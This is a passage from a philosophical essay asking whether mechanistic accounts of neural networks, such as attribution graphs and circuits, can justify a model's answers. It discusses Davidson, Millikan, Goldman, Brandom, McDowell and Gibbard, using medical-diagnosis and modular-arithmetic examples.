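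Davidson's argument doesn't show that they are, either. He begins with mental events and argues that they have physical descriptions, so his argument gives no reason to think that a model has mental events at all. McDowell already accepts the point about descriptions. Davidson denies strict laws on the ground that we have to make rational sense of people in order to say what they believe, and most normativists would welcome that.

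### The open question

G. E. Moore used the *open-question argument* against defining "good" in natural terms. If someone defines "good" as "pleasant", a person who understands both words can still sensibly ask, "This is pleasant, but is it good?" If the words meant the same, that would be like asking whether something pleasant is pleasant. Moore thought the question would stay open for any such definition. A normativist can apply the same test to reasons. "The blood-pressure features caused this answer, but did they support it?" seems a sensible question, and it remains sensible however many causal facts are added to the first half.

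Naturalists usually answer that two expressions can name the same thing even when it is sensible to ask whether they do. For most of history, people who knew what "water" meant could have wondered whether water was made of hydrogen and oxygen, though it was H₂O all along. The open question shows that two expressions differ in meaning, but they can still name the same thing. Davidson quotes the philosopher J. J. C. Smart making this point about lightning, which scientists describe as an electrical discharge.

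This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the open question proves that reasons are something extra in the world. But chemists could discover what water is because people already knew roughly what to look for, the clear liquid in rivers and rain. After the discovery, nobody who understood it had reason to keep asking whether the stuff was water. A naturalist needs a comparable idea of what to look for in the case of reasons. A normativist will predict that the question stays open even then, because it is a question about what to believe.

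The water example also fits badly with Davidson's view. "Water is H₂O" identifies one kind of thing with another, so it holds for every glass of water. Davidson identifies only particular mental events with particular physical events, and he denies that strict laws connect mental kinds with physical kinds. He warns that Smart's wording blurs this distinction. A naturalist who hopes to discover what reasons are, as chemists discovered what water is, therefore needs more than his anomalous monism, and many turn to causal structure.

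### Reasoning as a causal structure

*Functionalism* is the view that a state is mental because of its causal role, whatever it is physically made of. In the functionalist version of the reply, a system reasons if its causal structure mirrors relations of support. In such a system, when one fact supports another, the state that represents the first tends to produce the state that represents the second, and information that would cancel the support weakens this tendency. The preeclampsia graph does well by this standard and the model that learned from corrupted records does badly, but a functionalist can tell them apart only by comparing their circuits with facts about patients.

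In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies proposed a stricter test of whether a rule guides a system's behaviour. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies this test to language models. At one extreme, a system's outputs merely conform to a rule, and the same outputs may conform to several other rules, as in Kripke's example of addition. At the other extreme, a programmer has stored the rule in the system for it to look up. Davies used the term *tacit knowledge* for cases in between, where nobody has written the rule down but some structure in the system guides its behaviour as a stored rule would.

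He set three conditions. The system's inputs and outputs must represent something. A single mechanism must handle all the inputs that share a meaning, a condition he called *causal systematicity*. Those inputs must also share a property that sends them to that mechanism. Budding imagines a network that completes sentences about landmarks with "Paris" or "Berlin". If one mechanism handles all the sentences about the Eiffel Tower, changing it will change the answers to all of them, whereas if the network has memorised each sentence separately, changing one stored item will change only one answer.

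Davies thought networks of the relevant kind would fail the test. They represent "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs share no single pattern. Budding replies that similar patterns are enough, and that language models do represent similar meanings in similar ways. Her main evidence is a 2022 experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited single facts inside an early language model. After they edited the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, it wrote that people walking to the tower pass the Brandenburg Gate. The edits usually carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Other researchers later found that edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well, so Meng and colleagues may not have located the relevant mechanism.

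The example also shows that tacit knowledge is far from justified belief. If the edit fully succeeds, the model's wrong answers about the tower have a common cause, just as its right answers did, so the model passes Davies's test for tacit knowledge of the false claim that the tower is in Berlin. Budding sets aside whether "knowledge" is the right word. The test can detect that many answers come from one source, which is a good first step towards identifying the consideration a model acted on.

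Arithmetic gives functionalists a better example, because anyone can prove which answers are right. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that language models have structures that work like the kind of human understanding that consists in seeing connections. A model may connect different descriptions of the same thing or facts about the world, or it may find a principle that unifies many facts. Their main example of a principle comes from a 2023 experiment by Nanda and colleagues, who trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is 13 more than a full turn, so the answer is 13.

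At first the network memorised its training examples and did badly on sums it hadn't seen. After around 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. To find out what had changed, the researchers took the network at various points in training and disabled either the parts they thought were doing a general calculation or all the other parts. They found that the general method had formed before accuracy peaked. The final improvement came as a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

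The general method treats each number as a rotation, with 113 steps to a full turn. The network combines the two rotations by means of the standard trigonometric formulas for adding angles. It then scores each possible answer $c$ by how close it lies to the place where the combined rotation ends, roughly as follows:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers to be added, and each $k$ is a different speed of rotation. For 55 + 71 at speed 1, the right answer, 13, scores 1, but 12 and 14 score about 0.998. Speed 2 separates 13 from its neighbours better, but gives about 0.998 to 69 and 70, on the far side of the circle. The network adds up the scores from five speeds. The wrong answers that score highly differ from speed to speed, so only the right answer scores highly on all five.

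A memorised table could also have produced 13, but unlike a table, this circuit contains something that corresponds to the reason why 13 is correct. Anyone who knows how the circuit works can use the formula to prove that the right answer gets the highest score, even for sums that nobody has tried, and that would be an excellent reason to rely on the network's next answer. A normativist can fairly say that much of the justification comes from the mathematics, and that it also requires knowing that the task was addition modulo 113. But without the facts about the circuit, the proof wouldn't establish anything about the network. A mechanistic account can therefore be an essential part of a justification, even if it is never the whole of one.

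Beckmann and Queloz stress, however, that large language models usually run several mechanisms in parallel, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does when it adds 36 and 59. They cite work on syllogisms in which researchers found a circuit that handles logical form correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to how plausible the sentences are can overwhelm it. As a result, a model more readily accepts a valid argument that apples are fruits than an equally valid one that some apples are institutions. So a functionalist, too, has to say which mechanism counts as interference.

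### How strongly a neuron "speaks for" a digit

In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, the philosophers Levin Hornischer and Hannes Leitgeb try to quantify support by computing how strongly a neuron "speaks for" a proposition. In one of their examples, a neuron in a network that reads handwritten digits speaks with strength 2.36 for the proposition that the image shows a 3.

Their calculation uses 1,024 test images, each paired with its correct label. They record the neuron's activation on every image and call the resulting list its *reasons vector*. They also give each pair a prior probability. The reasons vector then changes the probability of a proposition $A$ from $b(A)$ to

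$$b^*(A) = \frac{\sum_{k \in A} e^{x_k}\, b_k}{\sum_{k} e^{x_k}\, b_k}$$

where $x_k$ is the neuron's activation on image $k$ and $b_k$ is the prior probability of that pair. Images that activate the neuron more strongly get more weight. The strength with which the neuron speaks for $A$ is half the logarithm of the factor by which this changes the odds:

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\log\left(\frac{b^*(A)\,/\,b^*(\text{not } A)}{b(A)\,/\,b(\text{not } A)}\right)$$

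A strength of 2.36 multiplies the odds of a 3 by about 112. If a tenth of the images show a 3, the probability rises from 10% to about 93%.

Hornischer and Leitgeb assume prior probabilities that make all the pairs equally likely, and the labels come from people. In the calculation, "The image shows a 3" is just the set of pairs labeled 3. If someone swapped the labels for 3 and 8 throughout the test set, the neuron would behave the same way, but it would now count in favor of 8 with strength 2.36.

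The number measures how closely the neuron's activity goes with certain labels in a sample. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn that finding information in a model's activity shows only a correlation, since the model may not use that information. Hornischer and Leitgeb therefore intervened on the network. When it was shown a particular digit, they altered the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against that digit. For every digit except 1, the network then gave a different answer every time. Making it report a digit that wasn't there was harder, and worked about 60% of the time for most digits, with 3, 4 and 9 as exceptions. Altering ten neurons in a small language model changed its classification of favourable film reviews to "negative" in 97.9% of cases.

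These experiments show that the neurons affect the answer, but not whether "speaking for" a digit is evidential support. A naturalist can say that evidence for something is whatever makes it more probable, so a dependable correlation is enough. But the correlation has to hold outside the sample. In the photographs used to train one network to tell wolves from huskies, snow was correlated with wolves. A neuron that responded to snow would have been strong evidence for "wolf" in those photographs, but misleading for a husky in the snow.

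The measure of strength also partly reflects the scale of a neuron's activations, which has nothing to do with support. In many networks, an engineer can double a neuron's activations and halve the weights of its outgoing connections without changing any of the network's answers. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4.72 for every 3 and zero for every other digit. Its strength for "this is a 3" is then 2.36, and doubling its activations would raise the strength to 4.72. But the neuron already distinguished 3s from other digits perfectly, so it provides no better evidence than before.

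The measure may still track something valuable. Hornischer and Leitgeb trained one network to have high strengths for the right digits and compared it with another that lacked this extra training. When they added heavy noise designed to fool the networks, the first got 44.6% of the images right and the second 27.1%. This result supports preferring the first network, whether or not its neurons literally have reasons.

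### Does being a reason do any work?

A normativist can use Davidson's point about descriptions against the naturalist. If a reason explains an action only under some descriptions, then an event in a circuit presumably justifies a diagnosis only under a description that shows how the event supports it. Nobody would defend a diagnosis by saying that a certain unit had a value of 3.7, even if this were the same event as taking the patient's blood pressure to be high.

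The naturalist can answer that causal explanations also depend on how events are described. If an explosion brought down a bridge, calling it "the most newsworthy event of the day" doesn't explain why the bridge fell, but the explosion still caused the collapse. She can likewise redescribe the event in the circuit and add how often women with such readings have preeclampsia. If any difference in what supports what requires a difference in some natural fact, she hasn't added anything to the world that science describes. This is a good defence of naturalism about what exists, but the added fact about preeclampsia comes from medicine, not from the circuit.

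The other objection is to the claim that mental events cause things *as* mental events. Raymont (1999), in *An Idle Threat*, attributes it to Jaegwon Kim, Ernest Sosa and others, and rejects it. Suppose a child throws a glass paperweight, which was a birthday present, through a window. The window breaks because of the paperweight's weight and speed, not because it was a present. According to Davidson, the strict laws behind every action involve only physical properties. So perhaps a belief about the weather moves someone to act only as a brain event, and its being *about the weather* is as causally irrelevant as the paperweight's being a present.

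This worry is easy to see in neural networks. A few numerical operations, such as multiplying activations by weights, completely determine a network's outputs, and none of them uses the label "preeclampsia". If what a state represents makes no difference, it is unclear what Davidson gained by insisting that reasons are causes. The wish to greet someone was supposed to explain the hand movement because of what it was a wish for.

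Davidson's defenders can reply that on his view causes are events, and events have their effects however they are described. *Anomalous Monism and the Causal Efficacy of the Mental* (1993) concludes that on his theory the mental is no less causally effective than the physical. This seems too quick, since we can sensibly ask which of the paperweight's properties mattered. A more convincing reply is to ask what would have happened without a given property. The window would still have broken if the paperweight hadn't been a present, but when researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, its answer changed. A critic can object that the researchers changed only numbers. But few people would accept the same reasoning about a heart, which would imply that its pumping does nothing to move blood because its particles do it all.

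This reply works for states that represent something, but it doesn't show that a symptom's being a *good* reason has any effect. Sellars expected as much when he called "ought" causally reducible. Justifying reasons don't need to have an effect. The missing footbridge justified turning back although it had no influence on the walker. The lack of an effect would be a problem for a naturalist who wanted to say that the model suspected preeclampsia *because* high blood pressure is good evidence of it. That claim adds little to an account of the features and their connections when we are explaining a single answer, but it is more useful for explaining why the connections exist. High blood pressure accompanies preeclampsia, so medical texts mention them together, and training on such texts presumably strengthened the link. No such fact about patients explains why the model with corrupted records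 links the same symptoms to gallstones.

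## Second naturalist reply: standards come from function and reliability

The training of Claude 3.5 Haiku may explain how it came to link high blood pressure with preeclampsia. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) argues that a thing's history can also determine what it is supposed to do, and so whether it is working properly. If she is right, Brandom's many-rules problem may have a naturalist solution. Many patterns fit a mechanism's behaviour, but its history would determine which one counts as correct.

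### What a heart is for

A heart pumps blood and produces pressure waves. On the causal role account of biological function, as *Rethinking Biological Functions* explains, both effects are functions because the heart does both within a larger system. On the selected effects account, only pumping is a function, since we have hearts today because our ancestors' hearts pumped well, not because they made pressure waves.

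Millikan holds a selected effects view that covers learned behaviour, words and tools as well as organs. Roughly, an item has F as a *proper function* if it is a copy of earlier items that did F, and it exists partly because they did F. An item can also have a *derived* proper function, which comes from whatever produced it. If a device's function is to do F by making things of a certain kind, then those things also have the function of doing F.

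This definition allows for failure without mentioning right or wrong. A diseased heart that can't pump still has pumping as its function, so it is malfunctioning. Robert Cummins ties a part's function to what it can actually do within a system, so his account can't say that a heart unable to pump is supposed to pump. Millikan adds that Cummins's view arguably gives clouds the function of making rain, as part of the water cycle. But nobody would call a cloud defective for not producing rain.

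Her theory can also handle the two customers whose identical networks answer 5 to 68 + 57. If one customer had commissioned her copy to add and the other had commissioned hers to quadd, the copies would have different derived functions, and the answer would be a mistake only in the copy meant to add.

Millikan accepts that, on her theory, if scattered molecules happened to come together as an exact double of you, the double's heart would have no function, because it would have the wrong history. Many people find this hard to believe. She compares the case to fool's gold, which people can mistake for gold even when they understand the word "gold" perfectly well. Her definition of function is like "water is H₂O" in that it describes what underlies the things we call functions, not what we have in mind when we use the word.

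If physically identical things can have different functions, nobody can tell what a circuit is for just by examining it. On this theory, normativists are right that a circuit sets no standard by itself, but the standard still comes from facts that science can study.

### Reasons nobody has thought of

Daniel Dennett makes a similar claim about reasons. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest. It knows nothing about competition for food, but there is a reason for what it does, since its foster parents will then bring all their food to it. Dennett calls such reasons *free-floating rationales*. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he argues that they existed long before there was anyone to represent them. On this view, a biologist who works out why cuckoos do this discovers a reason that already existed.

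Brandom (1995), in *Knowledge and the Social Articulation of the Space of Reasons*, says that commitments and entitlements, by contrast, are not "part of the furniture of the prehuman world". This conflicts with Dennett's view less than it seems to, because Dennett doesn't need to say that anyone could hold a cuckoo to a commitment. McDowell accepts that danger is a reason for an antelope to run. He could say something similar about the cuckoo and still deny that either animal responds to its reason *as* a reason.

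The bigger difficulty is that a free-floating rationale supports a behaviour only as a means to whatever selection promotes. Throwing the warblers' eggs out of the nest helps to spread the cuckoo's genes, but it destroys the warblers' offspring. Training may give a network's features rationales of this kind too, but they would be reasons for a diagnosis only if training promotes getting the patient's condition right.

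### What training promotes

Most neural networks learn by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts every weight $w$ by a small amount:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $L$ measures the network's error on some training examples, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The procedure strengthens a connection if making it slightly stronger would reduce the error, and weakens it if that would increase the error.

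Unlike natural selection, training involves no population of competing networks, and each adjustment depends on what a small change *would* do rather than on what ancestors actually did. But once a connection begins to reduce the error, it survives further training partly because it does so. Millikan says her definition covers learned behaviour, which seems closer to training. Some philosophers doubt that selected effects theories can give functions to traits that first appear during one creature's lifetime. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, replies that they have misunderstood Millikan's theory, especially the part about derived functions.

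A network's features might therefore get their functions from the training process or from the people who set it up to produce a useful network. These two sources can give the same feature different functions. In 2018, researchers at Stanford University reported that their skin-lesion classifier seemed more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler. Doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them, so a ruler is more likely to appear beside a cancer.

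Suppose a classifier learns from 1,000 photographs, half of them of melanomas, and a ruler appears in 400 of the melanoma photographs and 50 of the others. A network that answered "malignant" when it detected a ruler and "benign" otherwise would be right 850 times. Gradient descent would therefore tend to strengthen the connection between the ruler feature and the answer "malignant".

Now suppose a clinic puts a ruler in every photograph and uses the network on a harmless mole. The ruler feature activates and the network answers "malignant". If the feature's function is whatever reduced the error in training, it has performed that function. But the answer is wrong, and in this clinic the ruler was no reason to suspect cancer. So a feature can do what it was selected for without justifying the answer.

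If the network's function comes from its makers, who wanted it to detect melanoma, then the network has failed. This verdict is more sensible, but a normativist will say that its standard comes from the makers' intentions. Millikan would answer that intentions have proper functions too, and that the proper function of an intention to do something is to get it done. That answer requires a complete naturalist theory of thought, and her attempt to provide one remains controversial.

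### The functional theorist's best answer

A better answer is to look more closely at why the connection survived training. Fodor discussed a similar problem about frogs, which snap at small dark specks. In the ponds where frogs evolved, nearly all of these were flies, so we could say that selection favoured either catching flies or snapping at specks. A functional theorist can say that it favoured catching flies, since the other specks didn't feed any frogs. In the same way, detecting rulers reduced the error only because rulers appeared with melanomas. The feature's function would then be to help the network say "malignant" when a lesion *is* malignant, and detecting rulers would only be its way of doing that.

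On this view, the ruler feature can't do its job in the clinic, just as healthy lungs can't do theirs under water. The theorist can add that an answer is justified when the mechanism behind it survived because it led to true answers, and is now working as it did then, in similar conditions. This implies that the network's answer in the clinic isn't justified.

It also implies that relying on a ruler *would* be justified in the hospital that supplied the photographs. Of the 450 training photographs with rulers, 400 showed melanomas, so a stranger who knew the doctors' habits could reasonably treat a ruler as evidence. But a ruler shows mainly that a doctor was worried, so the network would be repeating the doctor's own suspicion to her as if it were a second opinion.

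This answer works as long as the labels on the training photographs are correct. But gradient descent compares a network's answers with the labels, not with the patients' actual conditions. The model trained on corrupted records links preeclampsia symptoms to gallstones because that link matched its records. Just as only flies fed the frogs, only matching the records reduced this model's error, so by the same argument its function is to match the records. To say that the model has gone wrong, the theorist has to appeal again to its makers, who wanted correct diagnoses and used the records as a substitute.

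So training alone sets a standard of matching whatever it rewards, which may not be the truth. If truth is what matters, a naturalist might do better to define justification in terms of truth from the start.

### Goldman's reliabilism

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, begins by considering attempts to say when a belief is justified without mentioning its causes. On one such account, a belief is justified if it couldn't be false. Suppose Nelson believes a very complicated mathematical truth because of utterly confused reasoning. His belief couldn't be false, but it still isn't justified.

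Goldman thinks such definitions fail because a belief can satisfy them and still have a bad cause. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation are bad causes, while perception, memory and good reasoning are good ones. The bad causes all often lead to false beliefs. So he proposes that whether a belief is justified depends on how reliable its cause is, meaning how strongly that kind of process tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. The process doesn't have to be perfect, and justification comes in degrees. A man who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards away has a better justified belief than one who glimpses it from a great distance.

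Even flawless reasoning can lead to false conclusions from false premises, so Goldman asks only that reasoning be *conditionally reliable*, meaning that its conclusions are mostly true if its premises are. A model's step from symptoms to preeclampsia may remain just as conditionally reliable when a nurse enters the wrong blood pressure.

Goldman says a belief can be justified even if the believer can't defend it. For example, a woman can still be justified in believing something she learned years ago from excellent evidence, even if she has since forgotten that evidence. He thinks young children and animals can have justified beliefs too.

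This reply seems to flatly deny premise 3, which says that no statement of what produced a decision amounts to a statement that good reasons support it. Goldman holds that a belief is justified if the right kind of process produced it, and he states the conditions for justification without using words like "justified" or "good grounds".

Goldman could still agree with Sellars that calling a belief justified does more than describe its cause. He needs to deny only that any further fact determines whether the belief is justified. He calls "justified" a term of appraisal and says that any synonym for it would be one too. He compares his theory to utilitarianism, which can identify right actions without defining "right". Sellars could answer that accepting reliability as the test is already an appraisal.

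Reliabilism doesn't make an attribution graph a justification either, because a process's reliability depends partly on the patients, and the graph covers only the network. But a graph can help a reliabilist identify the process. A skin-lesion classifier might have one pathway that responds to irregular borders and another that responds to rulers in the image. If the pathways differ greatly in reliability and nobody knows which one produced a particular answer, the classifier's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether that answer is correct.

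Goldman also considers an imaginary world where a benevolent demon makes most wishes come true. Wishful thinking would be reliable there, but it hardly seems to justify anything. He suggests several responses and isn't sure which is best. In the end he says that people count beliefs as justified when they come from processes that people *believe* to be reliable. That may explain how we use the word "justified", but it doesn't tell us which beliefs are justified, because communities can be badly wrong about which processes are reliable.

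### Real barns and false ones

A driver looks at a real barn in good light and believes it is a barn. He doesn't know that the local hobby is putting up barn facades, painted fronts that look like barns from the road. Goldman made this example famous in 1976, and Brandom turns it against reliabilism in *Articulating Reasons*. Suppose the driver believes that everything that looks like a barn is one. How reliable he is depends on the area in which we count barns and facades. In this table, each area includes the ones above it.

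| Area | Real barns | Facades | How often he would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The road he is on | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| The county | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| The state | 9,910 | 90 | 99.1% |
| The country | 58,910 | 441,090 | 11.8% |

The driver, the light and the barn in front of him are the same in every row. Brandom concludes that these facts don't determine which row measures the driver's reliability. He holds that the choice belongs to whoever assesses the driver. In the 1995 paper, he says that to take someone to be reliable is to endorse an inference from what that person believes to what is true. A passenger who calls the driver reliable is prepared to infer that there is a barn from his belief that there is one, and she might be prepared to do this in one place but not another.

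Goldman had noticed a related problem about how to describe the process. If we describe it so narrowly that it happens only once, it will be either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable. He tentatively suggests that a relevant process must be able to start from beliefs about anything. That would exclude "believing whatever the Pope asserts", which would be perfectly reliable if the Pope were infallible. But he admits he has no precise rule.

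A reliabilist can answer Brandom that each row of the table states a plain fact. Someone walking through a moving train is going slowly relative to the carriage and fast relative to the ground, and nobody concludes that speed depends on norms. This is a fair point about reliability, but people don't usually say that a belief is justified "relative to the state", so the reliabilist still has to say which row matters for justification.

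One suggestion is to count the situations that could easily have arisen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes *local* reliability, which concerns situations closely linked to the actual one, from *global* reliability across all or many uses of a process. The driver could easily have looked at a facade a mile away, so the county seems to matter more than distant states. This fits the common judgment that he doesn't *know* he is looking at a barn. How close a situation has to be is vague, but Goldman thinks the ordinary idea of justification is similarly vague.

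The theory of functions offers another way to choose the conditions, by counting only those like the ones in which the mechanism proved useful. For a classifier, that would mean counting only patients like those in its training data. The mechanism's history would then settle the question, but the result could mislead a doctor whose patient is nothing like those patients.

Suppose a skin-lesion classifier is right for 97% of 900 patients with light skin and 70% of 100 patients with dark skin. Its overall accuracy is 94%, but a doctor with a dark-skinned patient shouldn't rely on that figure. The usual advice is to use the narrowest relevant group for which there is enough data, which also rules out judging the driver by the five barns on his road. Brandom can rightly point out that "relevant" and "enough" are normative words, but this doesn't weaken reliabilism much in practice. Once the doctor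 aims to diagnose this patient correctly, she can learn most of what she needs to know from the classifier's accuracy in different groups.

### Does the believer have to know?

Brandom accepts much of reliabilism. He agrees that people can *be* justified without being able to justify what they believe. A woman who reliably spots lighted candles in dark rooms can be entitled to say that there is a candle in front of her, even if she can't cite her own reliability. But anyone who credits her with knowledge must be able to cite it, reasoning that if she thinks she sees a candle, there probably is one. So there has to be an inference from her reliability, but someone else can make it.

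She does have to understand what she is saying. Brandom imagines a twenty-month-old boy who says "The house is on fire." The boy isn't making a claim, because he has no idea what would follow from it or what would be evidence for it. His seven-year-old sister could make the claim, since she knows that it would mean the family should get out. Brandom complains that extreme reliabilists forget this condition and so have no good explanation of why a thermometer isn't a knower.

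McDowell thinks Brandom concedes too much. He holds that a woman who knows by looking that something is green must be aware of her own reliability, and so be able to say "I can tell a green thing when I see one". Brandom objects that this would turn seeing into inferring. She would have to notice that she is inclined to say "green", remember that she is usually right about such things, and conclude that the thing is green.

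McDowell replies, as he does about good light, that not all support works like an inference. The woman's observation *presupposes* that she is reliable, so she can appeal to her reliability even as she looks. In his reply to the 1995 paper, McDowell adds that someone who sees that something is so has a justification that rules out being wrong. A driver looking at a barn facade doesn't see that there is a barn, so he lacks this justification, even if it looks to him just like a real barn.

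McDowell seems right that people can be aware of their own reliability without inferring anything from it. This answers Brandom's objection, but it shows only that his requirement can be met, not that everyone who knows something by looking has to meet it.

### A doctor with a validated model

Suppose a family doctor uses a skin-lesion classifier that a large trial found reliable for patients like hers. It classifies a mole as malignant, and she believes it. If she knows about the trial, she can cite it, which should satisfy both philosophers. McDowell says his requirement causes little difficulty when someone infers one thing from another, and this doctor infers from the classifier's output that the mole is malignant.

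The philosophers are more likely to disagree about her trainee, who has used the classifier for months and now believes its answers automatically. In *Tales of the Mighty Dead*, Brandom says that trained physicists can observe mu mesons, a kind of subatomic particle, in a cloud chamber without inferring them from the vapour trails. The trainee's belief may be like this. If she understands what melanoma is but has never heard of the trial, Brandom could still count her as entitled to her belief, and the doctor could make the inference from the classifier's reliability on her behalf. McDowell would say that the trainee doesn't know the mole is malignant until she can say for herself that the classifier is reliable for patients like this one.

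Neither view requires anyone to explain the classifier's circuits. People can know their eyesight is good without knowing how a retina works. The classifier doesn't have to understand anything either, since people can draw conclusions from its output, as they do from a measuring instrument's.

But knowing how the classifier works can take away a doctor's justification. Goldman describes a man whose parents falsely tell him that his memories of being seven aren't real. He has excellent reason to trust his parents, so he isn't justified if he goes on believing the memories. Goldman therefore adds that a belief isn't justified if another reliable process available to the believer, such as thinking about evidence he already had, would have led him to give it up. A doctor who has read about the ruler problem and can see a ruler in the photograph is in a similar position, even if the classifier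 happened to rely on the mole.

### Is a good record enough?

Several philosophers defend opaque medical AI because they think reliability matters more than explanation. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, discusses Alex John London's argument from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't certain why lithium stabilises mood. London thinks we should judge algorithms, like drugs, by how well they work. Buijsman objects that a treatment isn't a decision. A doctor who can't explain how lithium works can still explain why she prescribed it. But she can also cite a classifier's record to explain why she trusted it, so the objection shows only that she needs *some* reason.

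Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend *computational reliabilism*, the view that researchers are justified in believing an AI system's results if the algorithm is a reliable process. They also argue that explaining an algorithm leads to a regress, because the tool that produces the explanation would need explaining too. Buijsman replies that a tool can correctly describe part of an algorithm's behaviour even if it leaves other questions about the algorithm open. Experiments on the original network can likewise support an attribution graph without a second graph of the method that produced it.

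Their idea of reliability includes more than test scores. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, gives the example of a system that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It would fail their standard even if it did well in tests, because experts have no reason to think that faces indicate criminality. So the standard already requires someone to judge whether a cue is sensible. A classifier that relied on rulers should fail too, but someone would first have to discover that it did, perhaps through circuit analysis.

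Buijsman's own argument in that paper is about whether people should *use* opaque systems in high-stakes decisions. He says explicitly that he isn't claiming justified belief requires an explanation, so he doesn't contradict Goldman. He argues that an accurate system may not lead to accurate decisions once people are involved. In one experiment he describes, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI system that was right 86% of the time. They were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for people without help, because they usually kept their own answer when they disagreed with the system. In another, 181 recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort.

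Neither experiment involved doctors. It is less clear that explanations solve the problem. Buijsman reports that common methods, such as showing which features of the input mattered most, have made little or no difference. Explanations designed to make a particular task easier to check did reduce overreliance in studies from 2023 and 2025. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system still leads to better results in practice, there is no argument from results against using it.

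A reliabilist can agree with nearly all of this. If the process behind a diagnosis includes both the doctor and the classifier, what matters is how often they are right together, which a trial of the classifier alone does not measure.

Buijsman recommends giving AI systems jobs in which the final decision doesn't depend on their answer. One system for suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests possibilities to consider and tests that would reduce the uncertainty, but leaves the diagnosis to the doctors. They can explain the diagnosis entirely by the test results, even if no one can explain why the system suggested those tests. In a Swedish study of breast-cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system examined the images independently, and a woman went on to further tests if either found signs of cancer. With this arrangement, screening took less work and detected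 more of the cancers.

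## Third naturalist reply: there is no separate order of norms to enter

Millikan and Goldman look for natural facts that settle whether a belief is justified. Other naturalists think there may be no such facts. They agree that talk of reasons can't be translated into talk of causes, but deny that this reveals a part of the world that science leaves out. *Expressivists* hold that people who call a belief justified are doing something other than describing it. *Debunkers* hold that science can explain everything people think and do without assuming that anything is really justified.

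### Accepting a standard

Allan Gibbard's *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) gives the best-known expressivist account of justification, on which to call something rational is to express one's acceptance of norms that permit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* adds that views of this kind may combine this acceptance with a judgment that the case fits the norms. On such a view, an obstetrician who says it is justified to suspect preeclampsia accepts a standard for suspecting the disease and judges that her patient meets it. She isn't *reporting* that she accepts the standard. If she were, a colleague who disagreed would only be reporting that he doesn't accept it, and both reports could be true.

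*Concepts of Concepts as Normative* (Gibbard 2009) describes the state of mind as something like a plan. People today are warranted in believing in natural selection, but David Hume, who died in 1776, wouldn't have been, given his evidence. Someone who says this is roughly expressing a plan to believe the theory if she has our evidence and not to believe it if she has Hume's. Plans can cover situations the planner will never be in. If a doctor says that bleeding women with eclampsia would be wrong even if every doctor approved of it, she is planning for that case too.

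The 1990 book also contains a formal model that pairs each way the world might be, *w*, with a complete system of norms, *n*. A factual claim depends only on *w*, but a claim that something is justified depends on both. In a simple example, a second blood-pressure reading has two possible results, a doctor might accept either of two standards, and the urine test hasn't come back yet.

| | Two high readings and the pain are enough to suspect preeclampsia | A positive urine test is needed too |
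|---|---|---|
| The second reading is high | Justified | Not justified |
| The second reading is normal | Not justified | Not justified |

If the midwife reports a high reading, the doctor can cross out the bottom row, but the top row still contains both answers. To reach a verdict, the doctor has to accept one of the standards. An attribution graph, however complete, only adds facts, which can rule out possibilities about the patient or the model but can't rule out either standard. So premise 3 is true on this view, simply because the columns are policies for what to suspect, which no instrument could detect.

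Gibbard designed the model to answer a logical objection. A doctor can say "If suspecting preeclampsia is justified, so is testing her urine" without accepting any standard that permits the suspicion, so Gibbard has to explain what "justified" expresses there. On the model, the doctor's sentence rules out every pair at which the suspicion is justified and the test isn't. If she adds that the suspicion *is* justified, only pairs at which the test is justified remain, so the conclusion follows. Critics ask why accepting conflicting norms should be a mistake, since people often have conflicting wishes. Gibbard's later talk of plans helps here, because a doctor who plans both to order the test and not to order it hasn't finished planning, whereas she could want incompatible things for years.

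Moore concluded from his open question argument that goodness lies outside the natural world. Gibbard thinks the argument supports only a claim about concepts. "Good" and "warranted" can't be defined in naturalistic terms, but what *makes* something good or warranted may still be entirely natural. He thinks these concepts are special because of their connection with decisions. Believing that an act is unwarranted and deciding to do it anyway is a kind of contradiction, like accepting the premises of a valid argument and rejecting its conclusion. Moore's question stays open because a person who knows all the natural facts still has to decide what to do.

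This suggests that a person who accepts a standard applies it to facts from the graph to reach a verdict. However, Gibbard also explores the idea that claims about meaning are normative. In Newton's physics an object's mass doesn't depend on its speed, but in the version of Einstein's theory that Gibbard uses, mass increases with speed. Two historians could agree about everything a French physicist in 1880 was disposed to say and still disagree about whether he used *masse* to mean the quantity that increases or the one that stays constant. For Gibbard, they disagree about which sentences the physicist *ought* to accept if he had the evidence for Einstein's theory.

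If Gibbard's idea extends to features, choosing between the labels "gallstones" and "gallstones or preeclampsia" is also a normative judgment, and whoever labelled the graph has already made some such judgments.

### Explaining why people talk of reasons

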